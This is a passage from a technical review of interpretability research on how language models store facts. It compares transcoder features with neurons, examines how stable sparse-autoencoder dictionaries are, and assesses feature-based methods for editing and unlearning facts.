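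Neurons may also work unusually well for studying grammar. The difference between singular and plural matters in a large share of English sentences, so a model benefits a lot from dedicating neurons to it. A model needs the capital of a particular state far less often, so that fact is more likely to share neurons with others. A fairer test would look for circuits for many facts, use neurons and transcoder features from the same layers, and check whether intervening on each circuit changes the model's answers about other facts.

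In the case study, Llama's neurons were enough to find several recognisable steps in recalling a fact. This rules out a stronger claim made for features, that such steps become visible only after training a dictionary. One possible reason neurons were enough is that many transcoder features and neurons are nearly the same.

### Transcoder features that match a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this by directly comparing weights to match features to neurons in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. A gated neuron has one output direction but two sets of input weights, row a of the matrix A and row g of the gate matrix G.

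When the gate is wide open, the neuron's activation is roughly the product of two inner products, ⟨a, x⟩ and ⟨g, x⟩. It is large and positive when x points along both rows, and large and negative when x points along g and against a. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units with encoder directions a + g and g − a and opposite decoder directions. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron. They measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, with a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7.

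The proportions depend on the threshold, the layer and whether one counts the features in the dictionary or their activations. The table shows four of the transcoders. The first two columns of figures use a threshold of 0.6 at one layer, two thirds of the way through the model. The other columns use a threshold of 0.7 and average over half of the layers.

| Model | Share of dictionary, one layer | Share of activations, one layer | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
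|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but on average they activate more than ten times as often as other features. By the stricter measure, they account for over half of the activations in the later layers of 7 of the 13 transcoders. The lowest share is 14%, for Qwen 1.7B. In attribution graphs, they make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except one, which had about 38%.

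A neuron feature usually activates when its neuron is strongly active, but it isn't an exact copy. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron, even when only each token's most active neurons were counted. This difference affects how interpretable the units are. In tests where a language model had to tell two units apart by the texts that activate them, it did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the examples came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the examples came from the whole range. A transcoder may therefore work partly by keeping a neuron's clearest activations and dropping the rest.

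### Do the other features describe the model?

A transcoder still adds something important if the remaining features capture computations that single neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with the Jacobian, a matrix of how each output of a layer responds to a small change in each input. A transcoder that works like the MLP should have a similar Jacobian as well as similar outputs.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3. It was the same with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with the other features alone. This suggests that most of the other features help reproduce the MLP's output but don't respond to input changes as the MLP does. However, the test covers only small changes, and the researchers ran it only on JumpReLU transcoders.

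Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how well features and neurons predict the model's behaviour. Keeping only the most active neurons and correcting their output with a trained linear map preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. They infer that some of what transcoders learn doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The comparison favours neurons somewhat, because they trained the linear map partly to match the model's original predictions. In attribution graphs, Gemma Scope transcoders left less unexplained than the same number of neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features per token did not.

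An experiment on addition gives a more direct causal comparison. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the layer's output, and removing them all reduced accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 features that closely match a neuron left accuracy at 75.2%.

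Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But adding them to the ablation lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%, so they look more like redundant copies of part of the computation than features with no influence.

The training objective also allows a dictionary to divide up a layer in quite different ways. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started training with encoder directions taken from the neurons, the share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss faster than from random directions. A dictionary's low overlap with neurons may therefore reflect its starting point as much as the model's structure.

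### Where a combination of neurons helps

Some features seem to separate meanings that individual neurons mix. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced a prompt in which Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, the model used three polysemantic neurons for "red" and had no dedicated one. The transcoder had "red" features that each combined two to four neurons and responded only to that meaning. In contexts where the "red" feature was also active, a neuron's activations formed a distinct cluster among its other uses.

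This resembles the earlier two-neuron example, where removing fact C without damaging A or B required a feature for the combination. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence preliminary. It comes from one case study, and they don't report what proportion of features combine a few neurons this way.

Because features and neurons overlap, treating them as two separate sets of candidates is misleading. If a transcoder feature is nearly identical to a neuron, an experiment that compares their effects is comparing a unit with a thresholded version of itself. A useful experiment would exclude the matching pairs, then test whether the remaining features improve on small groups of neurons.

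The overlap could also explain why the Dallas circuits in Haiku and Llama look alike, but this is uncertain because Haiku's features came from a cross-layer transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two small cross-layer transcoders, features that write more to later layers tend to resemble neurons less. The SAEs in *The Knowledge Microscope* probably overlap less with neurons too. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained SAEs on the MLP output of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for only 19.2% of activations, even with a threshold of 0.5.

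Dictionaries may have the most to add in the study of facts, because the overlap between features and neurons is usually smallest in the layers that identify the subject. In the first third of the layers, neuron features made up at most 33% of the nodes in attribution graphs, and usually less after stricter pruning. Shabalin and Piotrowski also searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for units that detect common two-word phrases, such as "public health". The text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the target phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with 0% for the best neuron.

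Recognising "Michael Jordan" is a similar task, since the model has to combine two tokens before it can retrieve anything about the person. But other studies have found single neurons for particular entities in early layers, so the contrast isn't absolute. It is also smaller in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, whose best neurons matched the phrase 20.1% of the time. This model divides each MLP into many small "experts", which gives it far more neurons per layer than the dense models in the study.

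## Inspection and retraining: what feature dictionaries contain and how stable they are

A circuit made of features can include only those in the dictionary, so a different dictionary might give a different circuit for the same answer. Researchers have examined dictionaries by searching a single one for features that concern factual knowledge, and by training several and comparing them. The searches have found features that strongly affect factual answers, but the best-documented ones don't encode individual facts. The comparisons show that much of what a dictionary contains depends on its size, its training data and its random starting point.

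### Known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They used the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked each model for their attributes. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and excluded the rest.

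For each feature, they recorded whether it was active at the last token of the entity's name, and computed

separation = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

To find features for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They calculated the score for each of the four entity types and ranked each feature by its lowest score. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top feature for known entities activates on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top feature for unknown entities activates on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

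The researchers then steered the chat version of the model with these directions on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it produced some invented answers. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, but gave an invented answer with the known-entity direction added. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

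These were strong interventions, since the added vector was about twice as long as the state it was added to. A different experiment gives better evidence that the model normally uses the unknown-entity direction. Ferrando and colleagues edited the weights so that no component could write in that direction, and refusals dropped sharply.

The directions also affected recall. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the end of a name made later attention heads, including those that extract attributes, attend less to that name, even when the model had facts about the entity. Since the same feature responds to players, films, cities and songs, it can't encode a fact about any of them or identify which one the prompt mentions. It seems to represent whether the model recognises the entity, or it could represent how familiar the name is, because names common in the training data tend to be the ones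 the model has facts about.

Lindsey and colleagues reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is the default and "known entity" features suppress it. With such a mechanism, the model would invent an answer whenever it can't retrieve the attribute but the name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, whose activation before the model answers helps predict whether the answer will be wrong. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 73%, where chance is 50%. In ordinary text, it activates on statements like one that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it appears to represent missing information in general.

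### Dates and concepts

Some facts are true only for a time, so a question about them has to specify a year. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, used graphs to trace such questions through transcoder features, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They considered only features that were active on the year in the question and influenced the answer. They called features "common temporal" if they appeared in the graphs for every year, and "common to the year" if they appeared in all the graphs for one year. Some "common to the year" features had descriptions about events, such as the coronavirus pandemic, instead of numbers.

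Changing the activations of 31 common temporal features lowered the model's accuracy on questions about 2020 from 0.91 to 0.38, while changing 31 random features lowered it to 0.74. The model's answers also shifted towards those it would give if asked about the most recent case. However, the model scored 0.51 on questions about the most recent case, which is higher than 0.38, so the intervention did more than remove the date. This may be because the intervention was strong. Govindan and colleagues replaced each activation a with −2(1 + a), which turns 3 into −8, whereas an ordinary ablation would turn it into 0.

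Adding a year worked less well. When the researchers amplified about 40 features for 2020 on questions that didn't mention a year, accuracy rose from 0.07 to 0.18, still below the baseline of 0.35 for questions that stated the year. For 2024, it rose from 0.08 to 0.09. These features represent a condition that many facts share. They help the model choose between answers, much as a relation does, but they contain neither the subject nor the answer.

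Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) had a similar result when they searched for the knowledge in a biology textbook. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, they ran the book through two Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 features each. Many of the active features tracked punctuation or formatting, and related biological ideas were spread over many features. They kept the features that were more characteristic of this book than of history and geology textbooks.

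This left a set of concepts with no relations between them. Winnicki and colleagues then linked features that occurred in the same sentences or that a transcoder connected, and used an automated procedure to label each link from those sentences. A label such as "produces" would therefore partly reflect the textbook's content, and wouldn't show that the model stores the relation in that form.

### Splitting and absorption

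A search can also miss a concept because of how the dictionary divides it. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for cities in Texas, while a larger one has separate features for Dallas, Houston and Austin. This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm if the researcher can find all the separate features and treat them as a group.

Feature absorption, mentioned earlier as a possible reason for poor results on RAVEL, is harder to notice. Here the larger dictionary still has a "city in Texas" feature, but it stays inactive for Dallas because the "Dallas" feature now includes the Texas direction. Someone who looked only at the examples that activate the "city in Texas" feature most strongly would not see that it misses Dallas.

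*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) demonstrated the effect with the first letters of words, which are unambiguous. One Gemma Scope dictionary has a feature that activates on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" points slightly in the "starts with S" direction. It is only about a fifth as aligned with that direction as the main feature is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to spell the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

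Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them all. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, just as being in Dallas implies being in Texas, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They didn't measure it for places or people, but geographical facts form the kind of hierarchy that causes it.

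In the Dallas example, ablating the "city in Texas" feature would change nothing, because its activation is already zero. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model outputs "Austin" without first identifying the state.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs recovered units that belong to the model, a large enough dictionary should contain all of them, and enlarging it further should add nothing. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

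"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether dictionaries are complete by *stitching*, which means inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the stitched version counts it twice. Most of the experiments used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

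Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. The meta-SAE represented each of 49,152 directions as a combination of about four parts from a set of 2,304. The "Einstein" feature broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. These parts resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

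The example is relevant to factual knowledge because some of the parts are attributes of Einstein. If a model's representation of a person already contains their nationality and profession, as the three-step account of recall suggests, the direction of a feature for that person will contain them too. Ablating the "Einstein" feature then removes several facts at once, and a researcher can't tell which part affected the answer. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein, so the result doesn't show that the feature is only a combination of attributes.

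*The Knowledge Microscope* seems to offer contrary evidence. Chen and colleagues trained dictionaries of four sizes for Gemma-2 2B, with one, two, four and eight times 9,216 features per layer. For 500 facts, they plotted the active features by layer and by position in the dictionary. The four plots looked very similar, and the researchers suggest that features may be insensitive to dictionary size, though they list this as a question for further work.

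The plots are weak evidence of whether the dictionaries contain the same features. A feature's position is only its index number, and shuffling an SAE's features doesn't change how it works. The plots could therefore differ for two dictionaries that contain the same features in different orders, or match for two that have none in common. The distribution over layers is more meaningful, but it shows where features are most active, not what they represent. Stitching is a better test because it compares the directions themselves.

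### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

A random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. They paired the features of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

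SAEs trained with different random seeds on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their 131,000 features. For Pythia-160M, SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42%. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Older SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token.

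Some of the unmatched features had good descriptions. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activation well, but the nearest feature in the other dictionary was largely unrelated. A feature can therefore look like a sensible unit and still be missing when someone repeats the training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space rather than a list of the features the model uses.

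Other measurements look more favourable. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritise consistency, reports a score of about 0.80 for well-trained TopK SAEs on language models. The score averages the similarity of matched features, so it can be high even when many features have no real match. If 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the other 30% only 0.4, the average would be about 0.80.

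In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the stability of individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other dictionaries had a close match for each feature, comparing only decoder directions. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Training on more data reduced the share of unstable features at first, but that share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

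The unstable features were also less important. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they responded more often to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. This is somewhat reassuring for research on facts, because the features with large effects are mostly stable. It is less reassuring for facts that come up rarely, since a feature that is seldom active may have little effect on average performance even if a particular answer depends on it.

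Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds often divide the same region of activation space differently. They illustrate this with artificial data containing 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lie in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the dictionaries largely recovered the same plane. If a model stored 20 towns in one plane, separately trained dictionaries might recover that plane but differ in which direction represents each town.

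The region in GPT-2 has far more dimensions than a plane. By the paper's measure, the unstable features occupy 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, and the stable features occupy about 80%. Agreement on so large a region is weak evidence about any single feature, so the explanation may be right for some unstable features and wrong for others.

### Training data

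The amount of training data, like the seed, affects which features a dictionary contains. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million, using the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma-2 2B, the table shows the share of features that matched one in the 500-million-token dictionary.

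| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The shares might be lower still if the seeds also differed. Two of the three matched pairs the paper describes have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the dictionaries started from the same random weights.

Other measures of quality depended on the amount of data to different degrees. Reconstruction was close to its final level after 5 million tokens. Scores for unlearning, which suppresses features to remove a model's knowledge of a topic, varied substantially, and more data didn't consistently improve them. In one set of ReLU SAEs, the score on RAVEL, a test of factual attributes, was 0.657 with 5 million tokens and 0.641 with 500 million. Two dictionaries can therefore do about equally well on such a test while having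 few features in common. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that studies making claims about individual features check whether those features are reproducible.

### Random baselines

Tests of features are informative only if meaningless features fail them. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, because a feature may respond consistently to a particular token even in an untrained network. But few of these features recurred across seeds, so stability distinguished the trained model from the random one, which a high interpretability score might not do.

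*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the SAE instead. In some of its baselines, part of the SAE keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts the rest. These SAEs came close to fully trained ones at detecting a concept such as sentiment with a single feature, and did about as well on RAVEL. An SAE with fixed random feature directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62.

This result appears to undermine the use of RAVEL as evidence that SAEs find the model's own features. But changing nothing scores about 0.5, so 0.57 to 0.62 is a poor result. If trained SAEs do no better in the same setting, the reason may be that they separate attributes badly, not that random directions separate them well. In either case, a study that reports a RAVEL score for a new dictionary should also report the score of a random one.

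Stability also has limits as evidence. Every seed uses the same training objective, so a distortion caused by the sparsity penalty can recur in every run. In the GPT-2 experiments, a ReLU SAE had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main TopK SAE. Absorption also occurs in SAEs of this type, so a "city in Texas" feature that fails to activate on Dallas could turn up in every dictionary. Neurons are perfectly stable by comparison, but this doesn't make a polysemantic neuron easier to interpret.

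### Rare facts

These results suggest that a dictionary will often lack a feature for a rare fact, even when the model has learned it. Suppose a small town's name appears once in every 10 million tokens of text. It would appear about 200,000 times in the training data of a language model trained on 2 trillion tokens. If an SAE were trained on 500 million tokens of similar text, the name would appear about 50 times, and in 5 million tokens it would probably not appear at all.

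A dictionary may not learn a feature for the town if its name appears only 50 times in the 500 million tokens. In a dictionary of 16,384 features with 80 active per token, the average feature is active on about 2.4 million of those tokens. A feature that activated only on the town's name would be active on 50, so it would hardly reduce the total reconstruction error. Using that feature for something common usually reduces the error more. The dictionary then represents the town with general features, perhaps one for small towns and one for Texas, and whatever distinguishes it from similar towns becomes part of the reconstruction error.

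A larger dictionary, or one trained on text about the region, might have a feature for the town. It might also have several, such as one for census tables and another for local sports. Training with another seed could divide these uses differently. A feature for a single fact about the town, such as its county, is even less likely because the fact comes up less often than the name. It would be what *Fact Finding* calls a microfeature, useful for hardly anything else.

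Measurements on large dictionaries are consistent with this reasoning. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, could list all the London boroughs, but a search of a dictionary with 34 million features found features for only about 60% of them. In dictionaries for the same model, how often a concept occurred was a good predictor of the dictionary size needed to include it. Leask and colleagues mention that the larger dictionaries had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. These measurements cover entities and concepts. The closest evidence for whole facts is indirect, such as the finding that unstable features are active less often than stable ones.

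Failing to find a feature for a fact is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't store the fact. It is also weak evidence that the model stores it in a way features can't capture, since a larger dictionary might contain a feature for it.

Uneven coverage also affects comparisons between features and neurons. Tests such as RAVEL generally use facts that the model answers correctly, and these tend to concern well-known entities, which dictionaries cover best. Features might do worse on obscure facts. Neurons could too, since they may have to share their capacity among many such facts. However, neurons were trained on all of the model's training data, including text about towns absent from the SAE's training data.

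## Weight editing: erasing and changing facts through features

Even when a dictionary has a feature for a fact, deleting the feature from the dictionary doesn't delete the fact from the model, because the two are separate. An editor can remove a neuron by setting its column of the output matrix B to zero, but removing a feature requires first working out which of the model's weights produce it.

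One simple approach works for features of the residual stream. If a feature's direction d has length 1, the editor can remove it from every matrix W that writes to the stream:

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

No component can then write along d. Ferrando and colleagues made this kind of edit with the unknown-entity direction, which represents the same property for every entity. Facts are harder to edit this way because a fact links a particular subject to an answer, and d represents only one of the two. Removing a "France" direction from every matrix could affect facts about Paris, Lyon and French wine.

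### FeatureEdit

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen and colleagues introduce FeatureEdit, which they describe as the first feature-based method for editing a model. The method processes each selected feature i in four steps.

1. They make a probe vector p with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else.
2. They multiply it by the transpose of the SAE's encoder matrix, h = Eᵀp. Because p contains a single 1, h is row i of the encoder, with one entry per neuron.
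3. They keep every position c where |h_c| is greater than 0.1.
4. They set the corresponding weights in B to zero.

The threshold is fairly strict. Gemma-2 2B has 9,216 neurons per layer, so a typical entry in a vector of length 1 is about 0.01. Fewer than 100 entries can exceed 0.1, since their squares would otherwise add up to more than 1. A feature therefore selects at most about 1% of the layer's neurons if h has length 1, but encoder rows can be longer, which would allow a feature to select more.

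It is unclear which weights the last step removes. Chen and colleagues write that FeatureEdit changes individual weights, which would make it more precise than removing neurons. But their equation sets all of column c to zero, just as removing neuron c would. They also use the feature's number, i, as the row number, although the dictionary has 36,864 features and B has only 2,304 rows. If the equation is right, FeatureEdit uses features to choose which neurons to remove, and the experiment compares two ways of choosing them.

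The experiment uses post-MLP features, which creates another mismatch. If these features describe the residual stream, h has one entry per residual coordinate, and the third step would select rows of B instead of columns.

### Erasing private facts

Chen and colleagues tested FeatureEdit on PrivacyParaRel, a dataset of 1,500 invented facts: 500 phone numbers, 500 home addresses and 500 email addresses. Each fact has six wordings, such as "Casey Thompson's phone number is" and "How can I reach Casey Thompson by phone?", for a total of 9,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned the models on these facts, then tried to erase them through either features or neurons. The approximate results were:

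| Measure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (private questions the model fails) | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Generalisation (reworded private questions it fails) | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Locality (unrelated questions it answers correctly) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Features did better on every measure, especially with rewordings, which fits the earlier finding that different wordings of a fact often involve different neurons. After the neuron edit, the model still answered about 75% of the reworded private questions but only 20% of the unrelated ones. This is unexpected, because an edit that does so much general damage should also have hurt its answers to the reworded questions. Perhaps fine-tuning had made the private facts unusually robust, or the model never knew some of the unrelated facts. But the model answered 70% of the unrelated questions after the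 feature edit, so if both edits were tested on the same questions, missing knowledge can't explain much of the gap.

The two methods also removed different numbers of weights, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many. They attribute FeatureEdit's better locality and perplexity partly to its needing fewer changes. Removing fewer neurons might have the same benefit, so a fairer comparison would measure how much each method erases when both do the same amount of damage.

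Chen and colleagues added the facts just before erasing them, so a public dictionary trained on the original model can't have learned a feature for Casey Thompson's phone number. The selected features would have to represent something broader, such as phone numbers in general, and removing them could erase other people's numbers too. The locality score may not capture this loss, because Chen and colleagues don't specify whether the unrelated questions included other private facts. Facts from a short round of fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than facts the model learned in pretraining.

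The researchers themselves call their mapping from features to weights "suboptimal" and expect a better one to require new algorithms.

### SCAN: storing edits outside the model

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mapping problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged. It uses public transcoders for Gemma2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and replaces an old answer with a new one as follows.

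1. They build an attribution graph for the old answer. If the matrix A contains the direct influence of each node on every other, the total influence over paths of all lengths is A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. They use these totals to prune the graph.
2. From the remaining features, they choose those active at the last token of the subject.
3. They train the decoder vectors of these features until the model gives the new answer. If a feature has activation z, original vector d and edited vector d̂, it contributes z(d̂ − d) to the change in the model's activations.
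4. They save the edited vectors and the list of features. For each new prompt, they build another graph and divide the number of features the two lists share by the number that appear in either. If the result exceeds 0.25, they add the stored change.

The second step excludes features that many facts share. For example, prompts about the native languages of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and Arend Lijphart, both Dutch speakers, activated the same two features in late layers. These features promoted the names of languages in general, so editing them could have changed the answer for both people.

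Liu and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits on each of three datasets: CounterFact, the question-answering set ZsRE, and WikiFactDiff, which contains real changes between 2021 and 2023. They compared SCAN with other editors, including MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts and several layers, and AlphaEdit, which restricts MEMIT's changes to directions meant to preserve existing knowledge. The table also includes MELO, which stores small sets of extra weights and applies them when a prompt resembles an earlier edit. The percentage scores are harmonic means of reliability, generalisation and locality. Here, reliability and generalisation measure how often the model gives the new answer.

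| Dataset and model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | MELO | SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Gemma2 | 4 | 29 | 50 | 94 |
| CounterFact, Qwen3 | 0 | 45 | 51 | 97 |
| CounterFact, Llama3.1 | 0 | 57 | 64 | 94 |
| ZsRE, Gemma2 | 9 | 59 | 69 | 99 |
| ZsRE, Qwen3 | 28 | 87 | 81 | 98 |
| ZsRE, Llama3.1 | 1 | 85 | 82 | 97 |
| WikiFactDiff, Gemma2 | 5 | 66 | 79 | 94 |
| WikiFactDiff, Qwen3 | 2 | 66 | 75 | 93 |
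| WikiFactDiff, Llama3.1 | 0 | 78 | 83 | 92 |

SCAN also preserved general abilities after 3,000 edits. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its sparsity, but how it stores edits is probably at least as important. MEMIT and AlphaEdit keep changing the same matrices, so damage can build up, whereas SCAN uses the original model whenever a prompt doesn't match a stored edit.

GRACE, another external method, stores edits and retrieves them by the distance between activations. On CounterFact it had perfect reliability and nearly perfect locality, but it generalised to at most 1% of rewordings. MELO, also an external method, generalised to 32% to 60%, and SCAN to 87% to 98%. Features therefore seem good at recognising the same subject in a new sentence.

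The overlap between prompts supports this. When Liu and colleagues counted only features at the subject's last token in Qwen3, an edited prompt's average overlap was 0.59 with its rewordings and 0.16 with prompts about other subjects. When they counted all the features in the graphs, the overlap was lower with the rewordings (0.26) than with prompts about other subjects (0.30).

But detecting the subject doesn't establish which fact a question is about, so after an edit to someone's native language, a question about their profession might also trigger the stored change. CounterFact's locality prompts wouldn't reveal this, since they keep the relation and change the subject. A test like RAVEL would, because it covers other attributes of the same subject.

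Liu and colleagues also used the graphs of 1,000 CounterFact prompts to study where Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B encode facts. About half of the selected features were at the prompt's last token, and over 75% were at either that token or the subject's last token. The features at the subject were mostly in early layers, and those at the end of the prompt were mostly in middle to late layers. This agrees with the account in which a model first enriches the subject's representation and later extracts the answer. However, a count of features doesn't show how much each contributes.

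### Unlearning by suppressing features

Earlier work on removing knowledge with SAEs also did not change the weights. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology. They used multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark and kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. For the older model, gemma-2b-it, that left 172 of 1,273 questions.

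In one case study, they changed a feature for natural selection and adaptation while the model answered a related question. Ablating the feature by setting it to zero had no noticeable effect, and the probability of the right answer stayed above 0.99. Setting it to about −20, a much larger change, made the model give a particular wrong answer with equal confidence.

A push this large might disrupt the model whatever its direction. To check, Farrell and colleagues kept the original features as detectors but pushed along the directions of random features. Unlearning became much less effective in gemma-2-2b-it. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked just as well, so the original features may only have identified when the text was about biology in that model.

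Suppressing several features at once caused side effects similar to or larger than those of RMU, a method that fine-tunes the weights to push the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction. The knowledge also remained in the weights, so anyone able to switch off the intervention could recover it.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends a conditional version of feature suppression. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, studied how dictionary size affects suppression. They fine-tuned four models on facts about fictitious authors, then suppressed features for one author at a time. They measured selectivity, roughly the rise in loss on that author divided by the rise on the others. As the dictionary grew from about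 4,000 to 64,000 features, selectivity rose from 1.1 to 5.5 in GPT-2 Large and from 3.1 to 6.1 in Llama 3.2 1B, but fell slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 2.3 to 2.0.

Hatua and colleagues attribute the gains to better separation of features. Some of the gains could come from better reconstruction, because they inserted the SAE's reconstruction into the edited model and compared that model with the original. A poor reconstruction raises the loss on every author, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Either way, the result is a reason to doubt Chen and colleagues' suggestion that dictionary size matters little. Hatua and colleagues leave writing the change into the weights to future work.

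### Writing the suppression into the weights

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model's weights to keep selected features inactive on hazardous text, while penalizing changes to its internal states on harmless text. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 68% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 77% to 74%. RMU, another unlearning method, reduced the two scores to 35% and 68%.

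CRISP uses features to specify the training goal, so it doesn't need to translate each feature into weights. But training may suppress the features without removing the information. The model could represent the same knowledge along directions that the fixed SAE doesn't detect.

PISCES, a method from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, makes the translation explicit. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of the columns of B, so an SAE trained on the outputs can also analyse a single column. For each column b, the researchers compute the amount m of every feature:

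m = Eb

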